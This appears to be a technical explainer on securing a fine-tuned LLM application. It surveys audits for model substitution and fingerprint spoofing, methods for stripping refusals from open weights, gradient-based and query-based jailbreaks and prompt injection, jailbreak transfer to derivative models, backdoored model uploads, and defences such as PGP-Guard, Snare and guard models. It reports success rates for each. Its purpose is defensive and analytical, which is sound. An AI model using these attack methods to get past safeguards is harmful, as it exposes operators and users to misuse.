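1. The auditor has the official model propose obscure numerical facts, asks about each of them again under different settings, and keeps those on which its answer stays the same.
2. The auditor asks the official model all the remaining questions once more and counts how often it contradicts its earlier answers. From this count KBF calculates *p*₀, a cautious upper limit on the model's normal rate of disagreement with itself.
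3. The auditor puts the same questions to the supplier. If *k* of *n* usable answers differ from the official ones, KBF calculates the probability of at least *k* differences when each has probability *p*₀. If this is below 5 percent, it flags the supplier.

GPT-5.4, for example, gave inconsistent answers to about 5 of its 317 questions, or 1.6 percent. That gives a *p*₀ of about 4.1 percent, or 13 expected differences. KBF would flag a supplier of GPT-5.4 only after about 20 differences, so an honest supplier has a comfortable margin.

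Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models in every combination that might tempt a dishonest supplier, leaving out most swaps for a more expensive model. KBF caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarm when a model was compared with itself. They then took five models and added role instructions, retrieved documents and different temperatures:

| Method | False alarms in 30 honest trials | Substitutions caught in 60 |
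|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| MET | 29 | 60 |

MET's perfect detection means little here because it flagged nearly everything. KBF's developers ran the comparison and had to adapt some of the other tools to the task, so a neutral tester would probably find smaller gaps. Still, MET's false alarms are consistent with Wang and colleagues' results.

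In the field, KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms. Six of the flagged endpoints sold Claude models. Seven platforms offered Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and KBF flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on only one. This suggests that cheaper endpoints may be more likely to be flagged, although Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and lost accuracy across their 24 endpoints.

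A KBF audit costs between a few cents and about 67 cents once the questions exist. However, KBF can only check a supplier's claim about which model it serves. The auditor needs official access to the claimed model, and a failed audit doesn't reveal which model the supplier is serving instead. The bookshop's assistant may also refuse to answer the questions, as it may with Stemma's exam questions.

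### Only some requests go elsewhere

A supplier can save money and be harder to catch by sending only one request in ten to a cheaper model. Most answers then still come from the advertised model, so a test that averages over all of them may not detect the substitution. AgentProv failed to detect that GPT-4o mini was replacing GPT-4o once half the requests went to the real GPT-4o.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present IRIS, which asks for short random strings of digits or coin flips and looks for individual answers that the claimed model would rarely give. They call such an answer a "tell". If a supplier diverts a share ε of the requests, and the substitute produces a tell with probability *q*, the chance of seeing at least one tell in *m* requests is

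1 − (1 − ε*q*)^*m*

To keep the chance of missing the substitution below δ, the auditor needs about ln(1/δ) / (ε*q*) requests, where ε is the share of requests diverted to the substitute and *q* is the share of the substitute's answers that contain a tell. If a tenth of the requests are diverted, half of the substitute's answers contain a tell and the auditor accepts a 5 percent chance of a miss, that is 3.0 / 0.05, or 60 requests. Halving the diverted share doubles the number. This holds only if the genuine model almost never produces a tell. When the two models' answers overlap heavily, halving the share quadruples the number of requests.

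IRIS can also estimate the share of requests diverted to a substitute model. If the genuine model produces tells 2 percent of the time, the substitute 52 percent and the suspect service 17 percent, the estimate is (0.17 − 0.02) / (0.52 − 0.02), or 30 percent. If the auditor has no samples from the substitute, IRIS gives only a lower limit on the share.

The researchers simulated diversion using real answers from 17 models, which gives 272 ordered pairs. With 30 percent of requests diverted and 80 requests per audit, IRIS caught 85 percent of cases and raised false alarms in 1.7 percent of honest audits. The detection rate is an average over the 218 pairs that IRIS could separate clearly. The other 54 were mostly pairs of closely related models, and if IRIS had missed all of them, the overall rate would be about 68 percent. IRIS can also flag a different host of the same model. When the researchers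 compared several hosts of one open-weight model, IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts, which they attributed to quantisation and differences in the serving software.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with such harmless differences by using the claimed model's weights. They run each returned answer through a local copy and measure how surprising its words are. For an answer whose tokens have surprise *s*ₜ, where the model would expect an average of *H*ₜ and a variance of σₜ², the score is

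*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

An unusual temperature shifts the scores of all a host's answers together, while diverted requests produce a few very strange answers among normal ones. API-TAIL therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, then counts the answers with *z* above 3. The limit on this count comes from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 settings that an honest host might use. For one group of tests, the limit was 7 in 200 answers. With that limit, if a supplier diverts about 20 of 200 requests, API-TAIL detects it when at least eight answers have *z* above 3.

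When 10 percent of 200 requests were diverted, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. The median was 99 percent. The other three combinations all involved Qwen3.6-27B served in place of its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. Detection was 33 and 42 percent on short answers from two hosts, and zero on long answers from one of them. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent for each of 26 honest hosts. MET and RUT, recalibrated to tolerate the same honest settings, detected nothing in the main short-answer tests.

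| | IRIS | API-TAIL |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor needs | Samples from the official model | The claimed model's weights |
| Usable for proprietary models | Yes | No |
| Diverted share in the main test | 30% | 10% |
| Requests | 80 | 200 |
| Detection | 85% on average, for separable pairs | 0% to 100%, median 99% |
| Names the substitute | Yes, if it has samples of it | No |

API-TAIL looks better for an operator that rents an open-weight model, and IRIS is one of the few options for an operator that rents Claude or GPT. Neither fully solves the problem of hidden prompts. One host openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged that host in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones.

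Both methods were also tested mainly on suppliers that divert requests at random. A real router may choose a model based on the content of the request, so requests for random digits could all go to one model while ordinary customers' requests go to another. API-TAIL and RUT have an advantage because they can use the questions customers ask.

### Hiding or imitating a fingerprint

An operator may also want to hide which model it runs. The LLMmap paper tests a defence for an operator that knows the kinds of question LLMmap asks. A filter checks every answer for the name of a model or its maker, or for typical refusal phrases. If it finds any of these, it replaces the answer with either a fixed sentence declining to reply or an answer from a randomly chosen model. Both versions cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, and using answers from random models reduced it more.

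The defence makes the assistant less useful. A customer who asks the bookshop for a history of Google would trigger the filter, because the answer names a company that makes models. Replacing refusals is worse, since the substitute model may answer a question the original rightly declined. The protection also doesn't last. When the developers swapped the two blocked types of question for others, LLMmap's accuracy returned to about its former level. An operator can't block every revealing question without also blocking customers' requests, because ordinary requests reveal a model's identity too.

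A supplier may have more to gain from imitating a better model. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) showed with its GhostPrint method that a dishonest supplier can spoof common fingerprinting audits. The published success rates of most tests therefore apply only to suppliers that don't try to cheat them. *STEMMA* states this assumption.

The best available defence against imitation is to ask new questions. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to copy a larger model's tool choices on 48 tasks. The small model passed AgentProv on those tasks but failed on 12 new ones. Instructions to imitate the larger model didn't work at all, even with examples. An auditor should keep some questions private and replace them regularly, which is easy with AgentProv and KBF because both can generate more. However, this was only one imitation attempt with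 one pair of models, and a determined supplier might do better.

### How much a match is worth

Even an honest match can mislead if the tester had little reason to expect it. Stemma detected 87.8 percent of related pairs with false positives of at most 1 percent. It is tempting to conclude that a match is 99 percent certain, but the answer depends on how likely the relationship was before the test. If that probability is *p*, then after a match it becomes

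0.878*p* / (0.878*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

Suppose the tester picks Llama 3.1 from a long list of candidates, and 2 percent of comparable applications descend from it. Among 1,000 such applications, 20 are derivatives and about 17.6 of them match. Of the other 980, about 9.8 match by accident. A match is therefore correct in about 17.6 of 27.4 cases, or 64 percent.

Now suppose the bookshop's supplier has a Llama licence notice on its website, and the tester puts the initial probability of a Llama derivative at 30 percent. Out of 1,000 such cases, 263 derivatives and only 7 other models match, so a match raises the probability to about 97 percent. The same test result supports a much firmer conclusion because the tester had already found the licence notice. If there is no match, the probability falls to about 5 percent.

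These figures depend heavily on the false positive rate. If the bookshop's system prompt raised it from 1 to 7 percent, they would drop to about 20 and 84 percent. A second test helps most when its weaknesses differ from those of the first. Two tests that both compare wording may fail for the same reason, but a hidden prompt that changes the wording may not affect token-count differences or tool choices.

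### What a wrong name costs

The less serious harm is wasted time. A tester who wrongly believes that PaigeTurner is based on Llama will spend part of a short engagement on tests that have little to do with the bookshop's model.

False assurance is more serious. If those tests fail, the tester may report that the assistant resists known attacks on its model when nobody has tried the attacks that matter. In the shadow-API audit, Zhang and colleagues used the same jailbreak method to send the same harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash through Google and through the three resellers. The average harmfulness score was 0.90 at Google and about 0.67 at the resellers. Somebody who rehearsed through a reseller would have judged the model safer than it is, and LLMmap would have identified it as the right one. This is another reason to confirm results on the live application, and the tester should state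 which conclusions depend on the model's name.

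## What do public weights add to an attack on an application?

Suppose the match is right and PaigeTurner does descend from Llama 3.1. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 and either retrain their copy until it no longer refuses anything or use it to practice attacks on the bookshop. Only the second use threatens the bookshop directly, though people often confuse the two.

### Removing the safeguards from a private copy

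Anyone who has a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). One way is to suppress a single direction in the model's internal activity on which its refusals largely depend. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, cite earlier work in which this made Qwen chat models comply with up to about 80 percent of a standard set of harmful requests. AISI's testers mostly didn't need to change anything. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of their hacking exercises, but they got past the refusal by trying a few more times.

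Changing a copy of Llama elsewhere doesn't affect which requests the bookshop's copy of PaigeTurner refuses, because that copy is on the bookshop's server. Public weights do create a serious public safety problem, since the developer can't monitor or ban the people who use them, especially now that the best open-weight models are only months behind proprietary ones at hacking.

A modified copy could still help an attacker indirectly, because automated attacks often use one language model to write attacks on another. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that safety-trained models sometimes refused this work or wrote injections that warned the target not to trust them. A model without safeguards presumably wouldn't do either, but the attacking model's skill also matters. Injections that GPT-5 wrote to work across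 many tasks succeeded against the small model Qwen3-4B 45.2 percent of the time, compared with 10.7 percent for those written by GPT-5 mini.

### Rehearsing on a local copy

An attacker can prepare the input on a local copy of the model, so the bookshop sees nothing until the finished input arrives, possibly as a single message. Only the price of computing limits the number of local attempts.

The weights can also make the search for that input more efficient. As a harmless example, an attacker might try to make the assistant begin with "Ahoy" by adding 20 tokens of nonsense to a question. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Snare* that a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens allows over 10¹⁰⁰ such additions. Even changing one of the 20 tokens gives about two million options. Without the weights, the attacker would have to try an option on the model to learn whether it helps.

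An attacker with the weights can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each number in the input would change the output. Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers, *e*. If *L* measures how unlikely "Ahoy" is, and *g* is the gradient of *L* at one position, then replacing the token there changes *L* by roughly

*g* · (*e*(new) − *e*(old))

A single calculation gives *g* for all 20 positions. The attacker can then estimate the effect of each of the two million replacements and test only the most promising ones.

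The estimate is rough because it assumes a small change, and replacing a token is a large one. Hofer and colleagues measured how much the estimate helps in attacks on agents. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings in which an agent handles office email and files, bank payments, travel bookings or team chat. They tested 80 pairs, each combining an ordinary task with malicious instructions hidden in something the agent reads, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the malicious action.

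Against Qwen3-4B, the gradient-based attack succeeded in about 24 percent of cases. A black-box attack, in which GPT-5 wrote injections in plain language and revised them after seeing the agent's responses, succeeded in about 45 percent. When the attacker prepared for a single task, the black-box attack took 0.6 hours per run and the gradient-based attack took 1.5. In two of the four settings, the researchers then replaced the gradient's suggestions with random ones, and the success rate was about 33 percent, compared with 25 percent for the gradient. The random version still used the model's probabilities to choose among the suggestions, so it needed more than the agent's text output.

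Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, describe gradient-based attacks as highly effective but computationally demanding, and MITRE ranks white-box optimisation above the alternatives for predictive AI. Hofer's results don't support that ranking for prompt injection against a small agent model. The local copy is still useful to an attacker who prefers the black-box method, because they can run that method on it without anyone watching.

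### From the bare model to the application

An input that works on the bare model may fail in the bookshop's chat box, because the application layer adds text that an outsider mostly can't see. Nonsense text is especially likely to fail, because the tokenizer may split it differently when other text surrounds it, which Hofer and colleagues had to guard against. An input filter may also recognise it. Even if the model produces the unwanted answer, an output filter may stop it.

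The same model can also be much easier to attack in one application than in another. When the malicious instruction was inserted as a plain sentence, Qwen3-4B followed it about 25 percent of the time in the team-chat setting and almost never in the office or travel settings.

An attacker can allow for such differences by preparing one input for many situations. GPT-5 wrote injections for tasks in three of the settings, and they worked almost as well on Qwen3-4B in the fourth, travel. Injections made with the gradient lost more of their effect. In all these tests the attacker knew the prompt format and the list of tools, but somebody attacking the bookshop would have to guess both.

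### Weaknesses that derivatives inherit

The bookshop's attacker faces a further difficulty because they have Llama's weights but not PaigeTurner's. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, December 2025, later revised) measured how well jailbreaks survive fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, separately on each of five public datasets (two of general instructions, two of programming and one of school mathematics), producing 40 derivatives. Their simulated attacker has the base model's weights but can't send the derivative any questions before the attack.

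The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests for which a jailbreak succeeded, averaged over each base model's five derivatives. A jailbreak prepared on the base counted only if it worked on both the base and the derivative. GCG is an older gradient-based method, and PGP is the paper's own method.

| Base model | GCG, prepared on the derivative | GCG, prepared on the base | PGP, prepared on the base | PGP, with the proposed defence |
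|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4 | 24.4 | 69.6 | 18.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6 | 9.4 | 62.6 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8 | 12.4 | 75.8 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8 | 17.2 | 89.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4 | 17.8 | 71.0 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0 | 30.0 | 86.2 | 31.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0 | 24.4 | 67.2 | 23.4 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 70.2 | 39.6 | 85.6 | 33.8 |

In the two GCG columns, average success fell from about 50 percent with access to the derivative model to about 22 percent with only the base model. PGP, also with only the base model, averaged 76 percent. Tan and colleagues attribute the inherited vulnerability to fine-tuning, which leaves much of the base model's internal structure in place.

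A language model judged which attacks had succeeded. Two people checked 50 of the attacks it judged successful on one Llama 2 derivative. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37, while the other 13 were vague or incomplete. Counting only attacks that produced specific, usable content would lower PGP's success rate on that derivative from 69 to about 51 percent.

GCG works much better when the attacker has the base model from which the target was derived. Tan and colleagues also used GCG to prepare jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B together. These worked 40.2 percent of the time on derivatives of Llama 2 7B, but only 0.6 to 21.8 percent of the time on derivatives of the other seven models. The lowest rate was for derivatives of Llama 2 13B, which belongs to the same family as Llama 2 7B, so knowing the family was not enough.

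This gives a rough idea of how much a good identification helps. Suppose the attacker succeeds 40 percent of the time with the right base and 9 percent with a wrong one (the average for the other seven). If a Stemma match is their only evidence and makes them 64 percent sure of PaigeTurner's base, they can expect to succeed about 29 percent of the time (0.64 × 40 + 0.36 × 9). If a licence notice makes them 97 percent sure, they can expect to succeed 39 percent of the time.

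The parent model mattered less with PGP. Jailbreaks prepared on an unrelated base model often still worked more than 60 percent of the time, although those prepared on the target's own base usually worked better. Results also varied with the model used for preparation. Jailbreaks prepared on Llama 2 13B worked, on average, only about 37 percent of the time against models derived from other bases.

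Other experiments give conflicting results on whether attacks transfer only within a model family. In *JailBound* (2026), a study of jailbreak transfer, inputs prepared on Qwen2.5 14B succeeded 24 to 50 percent of the time against four Llama models and 36 to 50 percent against three smaller Qwen2.5 models. By contrast, Hofer and colleagues found that gradient-based injections prepared on Qwen3-4B transferred to larger Qwen3 models but worked less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, all the models they tested from other families were proprietary, so stronger protection could explain the difference just as well as family could.

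**Attackers who can only send queries.** Tan and colleagues also tested PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to write jailbreaks and revise them after each reply. These methods succeeded 19 to 53 percent of the time on the five base models from developers other than Meta, depending on the model and the set of requests. They succeeded only 0 to 5 percent of the time against derivatives of Llama 2 7B, but the Llama models were unusually resistant, so that result alone would overstate how much an attacker needs the weights. TAP also beat the gradient-based attack in Hofer's experiment, where GPT-5 wrote the jailbreaks.

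An attacker can combine access to the public weights with queries to the application. When Tan and colleagues let PGP query the Llama 2 7B derivatives as well, its success rate rose from 66–78 percent to 75–85 percent. Most of its success therefore came from the base model, and the operator would have seen little sign of the attack.

Quantising the derivatives changed PGP's success rate by at most six percentage points in either direction. Further training on human preferences, which developers also use to teach models to refuse, lowered it by 5 to 13 points. All these derivatives were trained fairly lightly, with a single pass through at most 80,000 examples. PaigeTurner may have been trained similarly lightly, but a model with as much further training as Composer 2 might have lost more of its parent's weaknesses.

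The base models are also old and small by current standards. But Tan and colleagues also tested 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, where PGP succeeded 52 to 64 percent of the time. They fine-tuned these with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They acknowledge that full fine-tuning at this size could give a different result.

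Hofer's experiment included newer and larger open-weight models from the same family as the model used to prepare the injections, but not derived from it. The table gives the success rate of gradient-based injections in percent.

| Target | Prepared for one task | Prepared for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used for preparation | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
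| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |

The researchers included only injections that had already worked on Qwen3-4B, so an attacker starting from scratch would succeed less often. But a model nearly 60 times as large was vulnerable to attacks that someone could prepare on one graphics processor.

Common precautions did little against PGP. A system prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly lowered PGP's success rate by 2 to 19 points, depending on the base model. A filter for unnatural text stopped none of its inputs, because they read like ordinary language.

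Tan and colleagues propose a defence called PGP-Guard, which the operator applies before fine-tuning. It secretly rearranges the downloaded model's internals without changing its answers. One part shuffles the units inside a layer. Suppose the layer turns an input *x* into *W*₂σ(*W*₁*x*), where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are weights and σ is a fixed function applied to each unit. If *P* is the shuffle and *P*ᵀ reverses it, then

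*W*₂*P*ᵀ σ(*PW*₁*x*) = *W*₂ σ(*W*₁*x*)

The other part multiplies some weights by random factors and divides others by the same factors, so these changes also cancel out. The operator keeps the arrangement secret and fine-tunes the rearranged model.

With PGP-Guard, the attack's success rate fell to between 16 and 34 percent. The derivatives lost little ability. Their accuracy on school mathematics rose from 28.3 to 29.3 percent, and their share of valid Python code on one programming task fell from 83.1 to 80.0 percent. Attackers who guessed at random arrangements reached an average success rate of at most about 30 percent, even counting only the best of ten guesses. Each guess took 12 hours on a graphics processor.

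It is unclear why the defence works so well. Before fine-tuning, the rearranged model gives the same answer as the public one to every input, including every jailbreak. Shuffling shouldn't affect the fine-tuning either, because standard training doesn't depend on a unit's position. The random factors can affect it, because they change how far each training step moves the model, and they may account for the whole result. An operator should measure the protection on its own derivative before relying on it.

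### Weaknesses that fine-tuning adds

A derivative can also lose protection that its parent had. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports the experiment closest to the bookshop's case, in which open-weight chat models were fine-tuned on 5,000 pairs of real messages from booking support. The models strongly refused an average of 42.6 percent of a set of adversarial requests before fine-tuning and less than 10 percent afterwards. The damage was worst when the messages still contained personal data, as PaigeTurner's customer emails might.

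By contrast, Tan and colleagues found that their 40 derivatives still refused nearly all harmful requests made without a jailbreak. They used different training data and tested with plain requests, which are easier to refuse than adversarial ones. Both results can be right, and an operator can't tell in advance which one its own model will resemble.

Han and Takahashi tested models that people had uploaded to Hugging Face. Eight relatives of Llama 3.2 1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's instruction-tuned version. However, one of the eight was Meta's pre-trained model, which had never been instruction-tuned. Without it, the average drop is 3.1 points, and a single model accounts for most of that. Another model's score rose by 6.2 points, and derivatives of Qwen3 1.7B showed no average drop. A version of Llama that its uploader had modified to remove its refusals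 scored only 1.9 points lower. Either the modification had little effect, or an average over five benchmarks isn't sensitive enough to show it.

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) found similar inconsistency among 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. After harmless fine-tuning, models often did better on some safety tests and worse on others. A supplier who runs only one test could therefore report an improvement in a model that has become less safe in other ways.

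Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals if the data teaches it to answer questions it would have refused. For example, a customer might ask the bookshop for a novel about a poisoner. If Llama tends to refuse such requests and the email in the training data recommends Agatha Christie, training teaches the model to answer instead, and it may learn to refuse less in general.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested when this lesson spreads to harmful requests. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B initially refused 91 percent of the questions in one harmless training set and 94 percent in another. It complied with 69 percent of harmful requests after training on the first set and 5 percent after training on the second. The model could fit the second set with a narrow rule that applied only to those questions, whereas the first set required a broader change.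 Wang and colleagues ran each condition only once and designed the data to weaken the model's safety. Existing harmless datasets weakened it comparatively little in their experiments.

The model still seems to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after harmless fine-tuning. According to *DataShield* (2026), the two remain clearly separate in the model's internal activity, but its tendency to comply increases. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews earlier research that may explain this. That research found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the parameters, so later training could disturb it easily.

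PaigeTurner may therefore have weaknesses inherited from Llama and new ones from the emails. A tester can look for the inherited weaknesses with jailbreaks prepared on Llama, and can find lost refusals by making plain requests that Llama refuses. An attacker can exploit a lost refusal just by making the request, without any weights, preparation or knowledge of the parent model.

### Tampered models and serving software

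An outsider can't normally change the weights on the bookshop's server, but might be able to change them before the bookshop downloads them. Wu and colleagues describe retraining as the most invasive kind of white-box attack, with deeper and more lasting effects than any prompt. The attacker needs control of the parameters, and can get it by publishing a doctored derivative and waiting for somebody to use it. Such a model would be easy to overlook, since Han and Takahashi found about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models on Hugging Face.

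The uploader might plant a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. A backdoored PaigeTurner could behave perfectly until a message contained a certain odd phrase, and then approve a refund. Ordinary testing can't rule this out, because the tester doesn't know the phrase and there are far too many to try. A matching hash shows only that the bookshop received the file the uploader published, and the uploader may have planted the backdoor before publishing it. Some file formats for weights can also contain program code that runs when a computer loads them, which would let an attacker take over the machine.

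An operator that runs its own model must also maintain the serving software, which can have security flaws. A flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the server may also let them copy the weights and read customers' messages without a jailbreak. A simpler mistake is to leave the serving software's own interface open to the internet. Anyone who finds it can send prompts to PaigeTurner without the bookshop's system prompt and filters, so an attack that works on the bare model doesn't have to get past them.

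Knowing that PaigeTurner comes from Llama is little help in finding these flaws. The tester needs the name and version of the serving program and a list of the addresses that accept connections. If a hosting company runs the model, the host is responsible for most of this work.

### What the operator can do

Meta can't repair PaigeTurner remotely, so the bookshop or its supplier has to do it. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a repair toolkit from the company Lexsi Labs, points out that whoever fine-tuned a model is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage, and PaigeTurner was fine-tuned by the supplier.

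The operator of an open-weight model has more freedom than a customer who rents a proprietary one. It can inspect the weights, keep its users' messages on its own servers and stay with one version for as long as it likes. AISI says one benefit of open weights is that no provider can change or withdraw the model. But the model also stays the same for attackers, so a jailbreak that works this year will still work next year unless the operator changes something.

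Seth and colleagues group the available repairs by what they require:

| Repair | What the operator needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the weights directly | The derivative and reference models | Changed weights, within seconds |
| Repeat the fine-tuning with safety constraints | The base model and the training data | Changed weights, after hours of training |
| Train unwanted behaviour out of the model | The derivative, with examples of what to forget and what to keep | Changed weights, after training |
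| Adjust the model's internal activity as it answers | The model and calibration material | The same weights inside a wrapper |

The bookshop may not be able to repeat the fine-tuning if its supplier kept the training data, but it could edit the weights. For example, Han and Takahashi take a direction linked to safe behaviour from the base model and add it to the derivative as a small file, which the operator can remove. This raised the average safety score of the Llama models by 8.5 points, more than they had lost, with little effect on harmless requests or general ability. With Qwen, improving safety had a larger negative effect on one or the other. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the patch resists attackers who adapt to it.

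A higher refusal rate isn't always an improvement. An assistant that refused to discuss any crime novel would score well on a test that counted only refusals, but it would be useless to the bookshop. Seth and colleagues therefore measure refusals of harmless requests separately.

The operator can also add filters, such as guard models, which are separate models that check messages for harmful content. Du and colleagues compared defences on three open-weight models against five attacks that add text to a harmful request. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 53 percent of the time on average. Two of the guard models tested cut this to 1 percent or less, but used much more memory and time.

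Snare, their own defence, adds only about 16 megabytes. It trains the operator's model so that an attacker's search tends to end in failure or in an input containing rare "trap" tokens, which a simple filter can recognise. The attacks still produced a jailbreak 8.27 percent of the time, but the filter recognised all but 1.00 percent. The false alarm rate on ordinary text was at most 0.38 percent for Llama and Qwen, but reached 6.36 percent for Vicuna.

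The traps can mislead a search only if the attacker runs it against the operator's modified copy, so they don't affect someone who rehearses on the public Llama. A guard model addresses rehearsal more directly because it checks the finished message, no matter where the attacker prepared it. But if the guard's weights are also public, an attacker who works out which guard the bookshop uses can download it and rehearse against both models.

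## What changes when the model is proprietary?

Now suppose the tester was wrong about Llama, and the bookshop's assistant runs GPT-5, rented from OpenAI. Nobody outside OpenAI can download GPT-5, so an attacker can't calculate its gradients or test attacks privately on an exact copy. Three approaches remain: searching for a jailbreak by sending many queries, exploiting a published weakness, and preparing an attack on an open-weight stand-in.

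| Approach | Access the attacker needs | Typical number of queries to the target | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated queries | The application, or an account with the provider | About 8 to 50 per success against a model alone; hundreds of thousands against the strongest filters | The provider, and the operator if the attacker uses the application |
| Published weaknesses | The same | One to a few dozen | The same |
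| Transfer from a stand-in | The stand-in's weights, then the application | None during preparation, then one or a few | Nobody during preparation, then the operator and the provider |

### Searching by repeated queries

PAIR and TAP, in which a language model revises the attack after each reply, need more queries than some newer methods. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports an average of 7.9 queries per successful jailbreak for its own method, 26.4 for TAP and 35.3 for PAIR. The figures for TAP and PAIR include calls to the model that writes the attacks, so the target received fewer queries than these figures suggest.

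A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares 11 published attacks using the same number of calls to each target. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded 60.5 percent of the time after five calls, compared with 43.5 percent for a method that makes random changes to the text. After 100 calls, TAP reached 91.5 percent and the random method 96.0 percent. The better choice of attack thus depends on how many attempts an attacker expects to make before being banned.

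They also built their own attack, ReCode, which combines rewriting with two older techniques. They tested it on three proprietary models with 100 harmful requests and up to 20 calls for each request:

| Target | Eight published templates | TAP | ReCode | ReCode's calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33% | 50% | 85% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 12% | 80% | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 43% | 46% | 31 |

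The last column is the average number of calls per request divided by the success rate. An attacker doesn't need powerful equipment, since a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5 7B, did the rewriting. But knowing the target model helps. Removing one of ReCode's components lowered its success rate on GPT-5 from 85 to 49 percent but raised it on Claude from 46 to 57 percent.

GPT-4o classified each attack as a success or a failure. Each call contained only the attack, without an application's system prompt. None of the three target models is now its developer's newest.

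### Reusing published weaknesses

Attackers can try many published jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,405 jailbreaks in a collection of 15,140 prompts. Trying one takes a single message, and an attacker who knows the model can start with those that worked on it or its predecessor.

Published jailbreaks quickly become less effective, though. The eight templates in the table date from 2024. They worked on 89 percent of requests to GPT-4o in an earlier test by He and colleagues, but on 33 percent of requests to GPT-5 in the later one. The tests used different requests and judges, but this probably explains little of the drop, because the success rates for two open-weight models included in both tests fell by only 3.5 and 7.5 percentage points.

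An old technique can still be useful as part of a new attack. Removing a set of similar templates greatly weakened ReCode against GPT-5, even though those templates worked on only 5 percent of requests when the researchers used them without rewriting. If every published jailbreak a tester tries on the bookshop's assistant fails, the assistant may still be vulnerable to a variation on one of them.

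### Transfer from an open-weight stand-in

Early on, jailbreaks developed on open-weight models often worked on proprietary ones. In 2023, researchers used GCG to develop jailbreaks on Vicuna and Guanaco that succeeded more than 45 percent of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1 and more than 85 percent on GPT-3.5, according to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026).

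Recent results vary much more. The attacks in *JailBound* came from Qwen2.5 14B, and those in *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) came from another open model. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) reports a small preliminary test.

| Source | Proprietary targets | Success |
|---|---|---|
| *JailBound* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16–26% |
| *JailBound* | GPT-4.1 | 23–36% |
| *JailBound* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29–44% |
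| *ContextualJailbreak* | Three OpenAI and Google models | 77% |
| *ContextualJailbreak* | Two Claude models | 16% |
| *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* | Not broken down | 21% |

Part of this spread comes from how each team defines success. If *ContextualJailbreak* had counted only the most harmful answers, its two figures would have been 22.5 and 6.2 percent. Hofer counted a gradient-based injection as successful only if it made an agent carry out an action, and these injections almost never worked on GPT-5 and Claude. In *JailBound*, the proprietary models resisted better than the open-weight ones, but the study could not separate the effects of safety training, model size and the providers' filters.

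In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied when jailbreaks transfer between models. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open-weight models, and collected ten answers per prompt from each model. They measured a jailbreak's strength on one model as its average score over that model's ten answers. Stronger jailbreaks were more likely to work on a second model, and this relationship was most reliable when the two models were internally similar.

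To measure similarity, they recorded each model's internal activity on 10,000 harmless questions. For every question, they listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly, then compared the two models' lists:

similarity = (neighbours on both models' lists) / (neighbours on either model's list)

For example, if two models share 44 of their 100 neighbours, the similarity is 44 / 156, or 0.28. No pair with high similarity showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

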